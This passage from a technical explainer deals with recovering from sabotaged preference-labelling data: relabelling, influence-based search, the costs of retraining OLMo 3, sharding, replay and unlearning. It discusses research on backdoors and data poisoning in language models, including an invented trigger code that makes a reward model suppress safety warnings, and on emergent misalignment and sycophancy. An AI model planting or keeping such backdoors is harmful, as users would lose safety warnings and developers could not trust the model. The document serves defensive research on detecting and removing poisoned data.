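gain from swapping = 2 × (B − G)

Swapping a pair has twice the effect of deleting it, whether that effect is good or bad, so swapping is better only if more than half of the flagged pairs are really altered. The formula also slightly understates the case for deletion, because deleting a sound pair often does almost no harm when the model can learn the same thing from other pairs, while swapping it adds a false one. Swapping the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues' scores ranked as most harmful would hardly have been worth doing, since it would have fixed 47 marks and broken 38.

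Demonstrations can't be swapped because they have no opposite. Swapping also helps little if someone at S wrote both answers and made them bad.

The safest way to relabel the data is to have a trusted worker judge each pair again. The worker should see the two answers but not the old label, since people often fail to notice when a label has been swapped. At three minutes per pair, relabeling 6,000 pairs would take 300 hours, which is affordable. The 30,000 pairs in Xiao and Aranguri's experiment would take 1,500 hours.

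### Behaviors that filtering did not remove

Xiao and Aranguri's success may not be typical. Rosser and Lee looked for the data behind seven habits of OLMo 3, a later model in the same family:

- using bold text
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

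They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, scored every example for each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

For every habit except refusal, filtering generally did no better than random removal, whichever kind of score they used. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings", yet removing the highest-scoring 10% didn't make the model use that combination any less. The model also used bold as often as before after they deleted the bold markers from all the training data. Filtering with a probe did seem to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had hardly learned to act as an assistant.

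Rosser and Lee then trained the model on coding problems alone. Most of the habits appeared anyway, some more weakly, but refusal didn't increase. When they added the examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding problems, the model began refusing again, so refusal did depend on examples that a search could find.

Their best guess is that the other habits were already in the model. OLMo 3 had been trained on a lot of assistant-style text before fine-tuning, and almost any chat training may bring out that character and its habits. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint without that text, which fits the explanation. They used only 1% of the usual fine-tuning data and trained a small add-on, so full training could turn out differently. Still, a developer should test the checkpoint from before the suspect training, with some help to make it answer like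 an assistant. If the behavior is already there, it probably didn't come from V's labels.

A behavior can also come from much of the new data rather than a small part of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often OLMo 3 gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on about 260,000 preference pairs, although they found no pair in which a model gave in like this. They scored the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect.

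The cause was which models had written the answers. In nearly half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote every winner and a tiny one wrote every loser, and the large one gave in 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers and compared their rates with this number:

ln(how often the winners' writer gives in / how often the losers' writer gives in)

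It accounted for 76% of the variation between the models. A record of which model wrote each answer reveals this, but reading the pairs would not have.

The same experiment gives another reason to be careful with swapping. When Blank and colleagues reversed all the labels in those pairs, the rate dropped to 0.6%, far below the 12% before training, so swapping overcorrected the model instead of restoring it. It also taught the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers.

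### Why a high score doesn't prove a cause

A search can also rank the wrong examples highest. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, to 45% of a set of mostly unrelated questions. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered this rate to 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing examples at random hardly changed it. The scores were therefore informative, but because the whole dataset was bad advice, removing a fifth of it still left the model misaligned.

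When Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, a harmfulness classifier told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. EK-FAC's AUC was only 0.917, yet filtering with it worked at least as well as filtering with the classifier. Some bad examples evidently do much more damage than others, and the most obviously harmful ones aren't always the most damaging. EK-FAC's scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so a developer shouldn't rely on a ranking from another model.

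Rankings also depend on which number the developer uses to measure a behavior. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an image classifier simple enough for influence to be calculated exactly. Ranking the training images by their effect on the loss for an answer gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for the same answer. Both rankings were correct, but they measured different things. The developer should choose the number that most closely measures the behavior it is concerned about, such as the gap in reward between answers with and without a warning.

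Texts about a behavior may not cause it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind misaligned answers. They found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

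Gradient scores also work less well when a large group of documents teaches the same thing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* taught models invented facts and tested whether a search could find the documents responsible. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, one method's success rate fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. S's 2,000 altered pairs are such a group if they all teach the same lesson. Using a different loss and counting only the most relevant words in each document raised success rates by 35 to 72 percentage points, so part of the problem may be fixable.

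In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own attempts, which are even harder to trace. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a small model for answering one nonsense word with another, then looked for the attempts that had taught it to do so. A baseline that ranked training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behavior, did more than four times as well as chance. It matched or beat the best tracing method in two of three runs. Nautiyal's results for individual attempts changed from run to run. This is another reason to search the reward model's pairs first.

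### Can a search replace records?

The best evidence that it can comes from another of Rosser and Lee's experiments. They trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, which made it give misaligned answers on other topics. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest. For comparison, they also removed the financial advice using the true source labels, as a complete record would allow.

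| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge did as well as the source labels without using any records. With 800 answers per model, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% when the measured rate is zero. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method but helped less, so the number of bad examples found was again a poor predictor of how much removing them helped.

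This was close to an ideal case for the judge. Risky financial advice looks bad to any reader, and a careful saboteur would avoid anything so visible. Someone at S could write two sensible answers and mark the slightly worse one as better, or tamper only by choosing which honest answers to keep. A judge would find little evidence in either case, and even less of traits that pass through unrelated text. For those traits, Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that wrote the text.

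Rosser and Lee also knew that there were 6,000 bad examples, so they knew how many to remove. Half of their data was bad, compared with 1% in the running example. Their judge missed 2.7% of the bad examples and wrongly removed 2.7% of the good ones. A judge with the same error rates would flag 1,946 altered pairs and about 5,400 sound ones among the developer's 200,000 pairs, so almost three quarters of the flagged pairs would be sound.

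All these searches also need a symptom. The judge had a description of the behavior, the probe had examples of it, and RepT had answers the trigger had set off. If S planted a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, the developer has nothing to search for and would need records.

Xiao and Aranguri tried to loosen this requirement. They compared many ordinary prompts with many training pairs and grouped those that had changed the model in similar ways. One group showed that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests, but they don't claim the method would have led them to the specific habit with formatting instructions. The method could find a backdoor only if one of the prompts contained the trigger.

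Records show who made each label but not whose labels are bad. If no one has reported a compromise, a search may be the only way to learn that S should be investigated.

### Combining partial records with a search

Xiao and Aranguri got their best result by combining the scores with the dataset's records of which of 20 language models had written each answer. They counted how many of each model's winning answers appeared in the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, then removed every pair containing an answer from the four worst models. Harmful answers fell by 84%, with no measurable loss in math. But the four scoring methods they tried each produced a different set of four models, so a developer should retrain without each suspected source before blaming it.

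A score far too weak to pick out single altered pairs can still help identify a bad source when the pairs are grouped by source. Suppose a score flags 40% of altered pairs and 10% of sound ones. Over the whole dataset, it would flag 800 altered pairs and 19,800 sound ones, so deleting every flagged pair would mostly remove sound data. If the records name the subcontractor, however, the developer would see that the score flagged 20% of S's pairs and only 10% of everyone else's. For a group of 6,000 pairs, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than one percentage point. The developer should compare S with others who label similar topics, because an unusual specialty could also explain the difference.

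Records can in turn make a search more accurate by narrowing it. Take the earlier case in which 10% of V's records lack the subcontractor's name, which leaves 3,000 unplaced pairs, about 200 of them altered. A judge as accurate as Rosser and Lee's would flag about 195 of the 200 and only 76 of the 2,800 sound pairs:

| What the developer removes | Pairs removed | Altered pairs left | Sound pairs lost |
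|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs recorded as S's | 5,400 | 200 | 3,600 |
| Those and the unplaced pairs that the judge flags | 5,671 | 5 | 3,676 |
| Those and all unplaced pairs | 8,400 | 0 | 6,400 |

The judge would save 2,724 sound pairs but leave about five altered ones. If the altered marks are subtle and the judge misses half of them, it would leave 100. The sound pairs it saves are only 1.4% of the dataset, so the developer should discard all the unplaced pairs if it suspects sabotage. The judge is more useful when the unplaced pairs are a large part of the data or very expensive to replace.

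A developer can also prepare for a search while training the model. Training already computes the gradients that a later search would need, but normally discards them. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a way to store a compressed copy for each example, which saves one or two extra passes over the whole dataset later. If the developer files each copy under its label ID, it can quickly check whose labels pushed the model towards a new symptom. The stored gradients would help only with gradient scores. To use a probe like Xiao and Aranguri's, the developer would also need to keep the checkpoint from before the training.

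## Deleting the data and retraining

The developer now has a forget set, the list of examples it wants to remove, whether it found them through records or a search. Suppose the list is S's 6,000 pairs. Deleting them from storage keeps them out of future training runs but doesn't change the models already trained on them.

To change those models, the developer needs exact removal, which means training a model without ever using the forget set. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the pairs entered training and repeats all later training without them.

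Destroying every copy of the pairs may be a mistake, because the developer needs them to compare how well the old and new models fit them, and perhaps as evidence against V. It's usually better to restrict access to the pairs and have the training software reject any dataset that contains their label IDs.

### Choosing the restart point

To find the right checkpoint, the developer can draw a graph of its training stages. A simple one looks like this:

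```
pretraining -> mid-training -> SFT -> reinforcement learning -> chatbot
                                |               ^
                                v               |
      preference pairs -> reward model ---------+
```

Mid-training is a shorter stage of training on selected, high-quality text. The arrow from SFT to the reward model shows that developers often build the reward model from the SFT model.

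As when tracing derived data, the developer marks the data the vendor touched and everything that depends on it, then restarts training from the last unmarked checkpoint. The graph also needs arrows for less obvious connections, such as those from two checkpoints to a third that averages them.

In the simplest case, S's pairs trained only the reward model. The marks then cover the reward model, reinforcement learning and the chatbot, but not the SFT model. The developer trains a new reward model on the other 194,000 pairs, then repeats reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint. The reward model has to be retrained first because reinforcement learning with the old one would reproduce the same errors in the chatbot.

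If the developer also used the winning answer from each pair as a demonstration for SFT, S's pairs helped train the SFT model too. The restart point then moves back to the base model, the last checkpoint before SFT.

In the third case, the affected chatbot wrote text that the developer used to train its successor. How far back the developer must restart the successor's training depends on when that text entered, which may have been before post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that AllenAI deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into OLMo 3's mid-training data. If the affected chatbot wrote text used at that stage, the developer has to go back to the end of pretraining. It can then leave the text out or have an unaffected model write a replacement. If only the old chatbot can write the replacement, the developer has to repair that chatbot first.

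Restarting also requires the old checkpoint, the data for every later stage and the exact settings. With good documentation, even outsiders can do it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning from altered starting models, largely with AllenAI's published code and settings. But one dataset name in AllenAI's logs had since become a redirect, so it helps to log a content hash along with the name.

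### What retraining costs

The cost has three parts:

cost of retraining = stages rerun + replacement data + repeated evaluation

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing time for every stage of OLMo 3. The table below applies its figures for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model to the three cases. A GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip, priced here at $2, as in Ettinger and colleagues' estimate. The figures include no reward model, so the table assumes that training one takes 661 GPU-hours, the same as the model's direct preference optimization (DPO).

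| Where touched or derived data first entered | Stages to rerun | GPU-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Reward model, reinforcement learning | 96,600 | $193,000 |
| SFT | SFT, DPO, reward model, reinforcement learning | 115,300 | $231,000 |
| Successor's mid-training | All of those, plus mid-training and training on long documents | 167,800 | $336,000 |
| Successor's pretraining | Everything | 1,218,100 | $2.44 million |

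The last two rows cover only the successor, so repairing the older chatbot would come on top.

Retraining from scratch costs more than ten times as much as redoing only post-training (the stages from SFT onwards), and a vendor's labels usually enter well after pretraining. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls retraining from scratch "computationally prohibitive" for modern language models, which may be fair when the data to be removed is pretraining data. Both options would cost far more for the largest commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their costs, and the ratio may differ too.

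The proportions depend mostly on reinforcement learning, which takes 95,900 GPU-hours in every row. Most of that time went to generating the reasoning model's attempts at each problem, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the version of OLMo 3 that answers without long reasoning, reinforcement learning took only 5,706 GPU-hours, so the first case would cost about $13,000. *mSFT* (2026) puts all of OLMo 2's post-training at 0.3% to 0.5% of its total training computation.

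A developer that adapts someone else's model saves much less by restarting from a late stage of training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 2,472 including failed attempts, and only 327 for the rest of the training its developers did themselves.

The table counts only final runs. For SFT, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This took about 36,900 GPU-hours, twice what the table includes, and they spent another 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. Removing 3% of the preference pairs probably wouldn't change the best settings much, so the developer can try the old ones first. Searching for settings from scratch could take more than ten times as much computing time as the final runs, since experiments and failed runs made up over 91% of the total in each of OLMo 3's post-training stages.

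Replacing S's pairs would cost $18,000, for 300 hours of new judgments at $60 an hour. But if S had supplied 6,000 rubrics that each took a specialist four hours, at $100 an hour, replacing them would cost $2.4 million, about as much as redoing all of OLMo 3's training. Generating data with a model also uses energy. Morrison, Smith and Strubell estimate that generating OLMo 3's synthetic data caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final training runs together.

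### Splitting the data into shards

A developer that expects to remove data can organize training to reduce how much it must repeat after a removal. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known design, SISA. The developer splits the data into separate shards and trains one model on each, and the models vote on every answer. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model before each new slice. To remove an example, the developer retrains only that shard's model, starting from the copy saved before the example's slice was added.

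With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining for a classifier of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for one that reads house numbers. Both classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photos, removal was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy dropped by 19.45 points, because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from an already trained model reduced the drop to about two points.

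These tests removed a few dozen examples at most. If the developer spread its 200,000 preference pairs randomly over 20 shards, each shard would contain about 300 of S's pairs, usually with at least one in the first slice, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 models almost from the beginning.

The developer should therefore group the pairs by subcontractor. It could put all of S's pairs in one shard of 10,000, after the 4,000 pairs from other sources. Then it wouldn't have to retrain anything in that shard, because the copy saved before S's first slice was never trained on S's pairs. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that grouping the data most likely to need deleting makes removal faster. But each reward model would still learn from only 5% of the pairs, and the researchers' tests on classifiers don't show how much that would reduce quality.

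Later designs apply the idea to fine-tuning. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) trains small added layers on one slice after another, so that the developer can remove data by switching off the layers it affected. This assumes that the data was never used in pretraining. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) fine-tunes a separate model for each source and merges up to 2,500 of them. Removing data this way takes up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods.

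### A separate module for each source

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is a language model from which a developer can remove a whole data source without retraining. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several parallel blocks in each layer and a router that selects which of them process each token. Each data owner starts from the same public model, freezes it and trains one new expert on its own data. Because the public model never changes, experts from different owners can be combined in one model. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert.

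When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

A version with four sources averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but needed twice as much training computation. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, it scored 46.3. The loss of quality is therefore modest, but the combined model takes a lot of computation to run. The full version with eight experts uses 20 billion weights for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model.

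Deleting an expert doesn't quite remove every trace of its data. In the version that scored 47.8, a classifier trained on each owner's data picked out similar public text, which the researchers also used to adjust the router. If S were one of the owners, its data would have influenced the router settings for all the other experts. The developer would have to repeat this short step without S, or skip it from the start and accept a score of 46.7.

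### Replaying a logged run

A third design leaves the model as it is and keeps a detailed log of training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a log that lists the examples in each small batch, their order, the random seed, the learning rate and the step. To remove some examples, the software loads the last checkpoint saved before any of them was used and runs the same batches again. It replaces each removed example with a zero-weight dummy, so the other examples stay in their original places. It also sums the losses in a batch, because averaging them would give the other examples more weight when one is removed.

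Abdullah X tested this on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. After removing a random 5% of the examples, the replayed model's weights and the training algorithm's internal state matched those of a separate reference run bit for bit. The log for the largest model was 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. All the tests ran on a single GPU, whereas large models train on thousands.

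The replay took 3,136 seconds, hardly less than the 3,183 seconds of the original run. When the developer shuffles its data, some of the removed examples nearly always turn up early:

average position of the first removed example = (total examples + 1) / (removed examples + 1)

In a random ordering, the first of S's pairs appears on average at position 200,001 / 6,001, or about 33. It would usually be in the first batch of 64, so the developer would have to replay the whole run. Replay saves time only if the removed data entered late. Removing even a single example at a random position means repeating half the run on average.

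Replay is still useful for single-model attribution, which measures the pairs' effect on the model the developer actually used. The log also helps show an auditor what the developer did, because a model's weights can't prove that it never trained on a given example.

### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning eliminates most of these savings. If the developer had sharded its reward model, every shard's model would have helped score the chatbot's attempts, so replacing one would still mean repeating reinforcement learning. Based on OLMo 3's compute use, sharding would save at most 661 of the 96,600 GPU-hours in the first case.

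Separate modules have the same problem if the developer combined them before reinforcement learning. The rest of the chatbot would then have learned from attempts that S's module helped generate, and deleting the module wouldn't undo that.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that FlexOlmo's method of freezing all the shared layers while training each module separately didn't work for post-training. The reward for a math module stayed flat during reinforcement learning. In their method, BAR, the developer trains a separate copy of the shared layers with each module, then averages the copies when combining the modules.

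Deleting an expert from the combined model is no longer enough, because its copy is still part of the average. But if the developer kept the separate copies, it can average them again without that expert's copy and retrain the router, a step that used only 5% of the SFT data. This should give exact removal without repeating reinforcement learning for the other experts.

BAR scored 49.1 overall and a model retrained on all the data together scored 50.5, but BAR was almost ten points worse at coding. When Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues replaced an older coding expert with a better one, coding improved by 16.5 points and no other category changed by more than two points.

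This works for a compromised vendor only if its labels stayed within one expert. BAR's experts covered subjects such as math and safety, but each also trained on general examples, which could come from any vendor. Its reinforcement learning used answers that could be checked automatically. If a reward model trained on S's pairs had scored every expert's attempts instead, S would have influenced every expert.

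Replay doesn't help much with reinforcement learning either. A corrected reward model gives the chatbot different scores, so the chatbot learns different things and writes different attempts. The logged attempts are derived data, so the developer has to generate new ones, and generation took 71% of the GPU-hours in OLMo 3's reinforcement learning.

Even repeating the original run unchanged is difficult. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that developers usually generate attempts with one program and train on them with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities. Researchers are trying to eliminate such differences, for example in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026). If they succeed, developers could measure S's effect on the chatbot more precisely but would still have to pay for the new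 run.

The most useful preparation for most developers is therefore to keep the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning and to use as little vendor data as possible in training up to that point.

### Is retraining the gold standard?

With good records, retraining removes even a backdoor that nobody has found, which is a good reason to prefer it after sabotage.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* says that retraining gives the desired behavior "by definition". This is true if the developer only wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. But after a compromise, the developer wants a model that works properly, and retraining may not produce one.

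The forget set has to be complete. Research on exact removal grew largely out of privacy law, where a person asks a company to delete their own data and both sides know which data that is. Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly leave out poisoned data because their guarantee is stricter than such cases need. But that guarantee covers only the examples in the forget set. If 10% of S's pairs are missing from it, the new model learns again from the altered ones among them.

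The developer also has to remove derived data, some of which is easy to miss. For example, before OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, AllenAI discarded prompts that a model already solved too often. If an affected chatbot had done that filtering, the list of remaining prompts would be derived data, even though the chatbot wrote none of them, and the developer should redo the filtering. Strictly speaking, a learning rate chosen by testing affected models also depends on S's pairs, but that influence is probably too small to matter.

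Replacement data has to be sound, and the person who altered S's pairs may also work for the company that supplies the replacements. Replacing nothing is often safest, since losing 6,000 ordinary pairs barely affected accuracy in the invented retraining test. It's riskier if S supplied most of the pairs on some topic. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) warns that removing the pairs behind a bad answer can worsen answers to other prompts, because the model learned from those pairs how to answer them too. The developer can check for this by testing the retrained model on trusted pairs about the topics S covered. If the model does worse on any of those topics, the developer should buy replacements for them first.

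Finally, the developer has to accept some random variation, because retraining without S's pairs can produce more than one model. Abdullah X removed the same examples in three ways: by replacing them with dummies, by leaving their places empty and by regrouping the remaining examples into new batches. The three methods produced different weights every time, although the remaining data was the same. The order of the training stages also matters. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models fine-tuned on the same four datasets in different orders reacted very differently to the same further training. The developer should therefore keep the original order.

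For this reason, Bourtoule and colleagues define exact removal in terms of the range of models that training could produce. A retrained chatbot is one random draw from that range. It may have lost the backdoor and picked up a new fault unrelated to S. Training five versions and choosing the best would take about 480,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning at OLMo 3's scale, so many developers will train only one. They have to test it as thoroughly as any new model, including on behavior that S's pairs never affected.

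## Approximate unlearning

Retraining without S's pairs removes their influence if the forget set is complete, but in every case estimated for OLMo 3 it required repeating reinforcement learning. Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid that by adjusting the finished model until it resembles one that never trained on the forget set. This can take a small fraction of the computation, but it is hard to tell how close the resemblance is.

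### What counts as unlearning

Because retraining can produce more than one model, the formal goal compares two ranges of models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition. For every possible set of models, R:

P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

P(unlearned model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in R) + δ

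The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match, and if both are zero, the removal is exact. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is zero, and 20% of retrained chatbots would leave the warning out of their answer to the ibuprofen question. Then between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned chatbots would leave it out.

An unlearned model can still agree with much of the forget set. Two thirds of S's pairs are sound, and a model that had never seen them would agree with most of their marks because it would have learned the same preferences from other vendors' pairs. If an unlearned model disagreed with all of those marks, the unlearning would have removed preferences it should have kept.

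*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers now use "unlearning" for too many other things. Some methods only make particular outputs less likely. Others replace one fact with another, scramble the model's internal representation of a subject, filter its answers from outside, or train it to refuse a topic.

A developer could, for example, train its chatbot to refuse all questions about combining drugs. This would stop the dangerous ibuprofen answer, but a retrained chatbot would answer the question and include the warning. The refusals also wouldn't undo anything else the chatbot had learned from the altered pairs.

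Yoon and colleagues accept that controlling outputs is often enough when that is all the developer wants. After sabotage, though, the developer may not know which outputs to suppress. A model that matched one retrained without the vendor's data would lack even the backdoors that nobody has found.

### How the main methods work

A reward model with two weights can show how the methods differ. The model adds the first weight, θ₁, to an answer's score if the answer contains a safety warning. It also adds the second, θ₂, if the answer contains a warning and the prompt contains the code "ref. 7714". Training on S's altered pairs has left θ₁ at 2 and θ₂ at −5, so a warning raises an answer's score on ordinary prompts and lowers it on prompts with the code. Without the altered pairs, θ₂ would have stayed at its starting value of 0. For simplicity, the forget set contains only the altered pairs.

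The simplest method is to continue training on the retain set and hope the model forgets the rest. No retained pair contains the code, so the gradient for θ₂ is zero and θ₂ stays at −5. Noisy gradient descent adds random noise to each step, so θ₂ moves, but in no particular direction. Two other variants change only the last few layers of a network. CFk continues training those layers, and EUk retrains them from scratch.

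Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, raising the loss on the altered pairs. In the example it pushes both weights up equally, because both affect the scores in those pairs. By the time θ₂ is back at 0, θ₁ has risen from 2 to 7. The push grows from about 0.05 to almost 1 as the model gets worse at the pairs, so the method can easily ruin a model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version whose push weakens as the unwanted answer becomes less likely.

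NegGrad+ combines the two approaches:

minimize: β × (loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (loss on the forget set)

The retain set now holds θ₁ near 2 while the forget set pushes θ₂ up, but nothing in the formula stops θ₂ at 0. If training goes on too long, θ₂ rises above 0 and the model favors warnings unusually strongly whenever the code appears, which a retrained model wouldn't do.

SCRUB is a teacher-student method. The original model is the teacher, and the student is a copy that learns to match it on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set. It has the same problem as NegGrad+, because the method doesn't specify how much the student should differ.

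Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) needs no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters for the forget set and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter far more for the forget set. In the example, it would shrink θ₂ to 0 and leave θ₁ alone, which is the correct result. In a real network the same weights serve many purposes, so they can rarely be separated this easily.

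### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025; last revised January 2026) tested all of these methods except NPO. Each method received every poisoned example as its forget set, an advantage few developers would have, and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training.

The experiments used ResNet-18, a small image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, and GPT-2, an early language model with 355 million weights. GPT-2 was fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether a review was positive. Typically 1.5% of the data was poisoned, and up to 2.5% in some tests.

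| Poison | Effect on the model | Sign that unlearning worked |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Lower accuracy on all pictures | Accuracy matches the retrained model's |
| Targeted | The wrong label for one chosen picture | Errors on chosen pictures are as rare as after retraining |
| Backdoor | The attacker's answer for reviews that mention Disney | The trigger works no more often than after retraining |
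| Gaussian | No visible effect, but a trace of random noise in the weights | The trace is gone |

No method removed every kind of poison. The indiscriminate poisons gave the most encouraging results, shown here for 750 poisoned pictures:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.67% |
| After continued training | 87.71% |
| After SCRUB | 85.48% |
| After CFk | 71.20% |
| After EUk | 49.90% |
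| After gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10%, the same as guessing |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% |

With 1,250 poisoned pictures, plain continued training raised accuracy from 69.62% to 86.69%, recovering about four fifths of the loss. SCRUB recovered half the loss, so it seems too harsh for Pawelczyk and colleagues to write that it completely fails against these poisons. They put no limit on how much the attack could change each picture, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

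Continued training may repair indiscriminate poisons most easily, since it uses ordinary pictures and those poisons damage performance on ordinary pictures. It did little against targeted or Gaussian poisons, and none of the methods tried on the Disney backdoor removed it.

Success on one model also did not reliably predict success on the other. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted and Gaussian poisons in the image classifier, but it lowered accuracy by well over ten points, and it did not weaken those poisons in GPT-2. Noisy gradient descent reduced the Gaussian trace in the classifier more than any other method and kept accuracy high, but on the film reviews accuracy fell by about ten points.

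Earlier researchers reported better results for SSD against simpler poisons, such as a visible pattern added to pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their own attacks being more carefully designed. A fixed code in a prompt is closer to these simpler poisons, so S's backdoor might be easier to remove than most of theirs. However, "Disney" is also a visible trigger, and they report no SSD result for it.

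### A test that failed models could pass

Researchers often check unlearning with a membership test, which tries to determine whether an example was in the training data. The standard version flags an example as likely training data if the model's loss on it is low. If the developer sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of unseen examples, then after successful unlearning it should also flag about 1% of the examples the model was meant to forget.

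Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but that is very little evidence that they worked. At such a strict threshold, the test could hardly detect the forget set even before unlearning.

The Gaussian poisons allow a stronger test. The experimenters add random noise to some training inputs and keep a copy of the noise. For text, they add it to the numbers that represent each token. After unlearning, they compute how the model's loss would change if they altered the original, clean input slightly, and compare that direction, *g*, with the stored noise:

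trace = (*g* · noise) / (size of *g* × standard deviation of the noise)

If the model kept none of the noise, the trace averages zero. In one run with the image classifier, its average size was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy gradient descent, so about two thirds of the trace remained. The stronger test showed that none of the methods had fully removed the poisoned examples.

The test needs only one training run, while other sensitive membership tests need hundreds of comparison models. However, someone has to add the noise before training. A developer could prepare by adding it to a small sample of every vendor's data.

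### Why the methods failed

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move a model's weights much further than the same number of clean ones, so the limited computation runs out before the weights return to where they would have been without the poison. They found this larger shift in logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model.

The second is that the poison moves the weights in directions that clean data doesn't correct. In a linear regression, clean examples pushed the weights almost at right angles to the direction needed to undo the poison. The weight θ₂ is an extreme case, since the clean pairs don't push it at all.

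Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for everything. If too little computation were the whole problem, extra steps should have helped every method, but they helped noisy gradient descent and not EUk. The second explanation fits the failure of continued training well, but it can't explain why gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD failed, since they all use the poisoned examples. The two-weight model suggests that they may have failed because most of them have no rule for when to stop.

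### Preference pairs and the chatbot

Unlearning S's pairs is harder than unlearning film reviews because the pairs affected the chatbot only through the reward model. Unless the developer used direct preference optimization, it can't simply run gradient ascent on the chatbot with the pairs, because a preference pair compares two answers and a chatbot produces only one.

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* therefore corrects the two models in turn. The first phase runs gradient ascent on the reward model, using the pairs to be removed. The second phase fine-tunes the chatbot with the corrected scores:

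maximize: average new score on badly answered prompts − β × (distance from the old chatbot on well-answered prompts)

The experiments used language models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights, trained for dialogue or summarization. An open reward model, with a threshold set by people, classified 24% to 29% of the answers to 500 prompts as unsatisfactory. A search linked these answers to 836 to 1,073 preference pairs, or 2.1% to 2.4% of the reward model's data, none of which had been planted. In one example, a pair about comfortable casual trousers had apparently led the chatbot to recommend leggings for a job interview.

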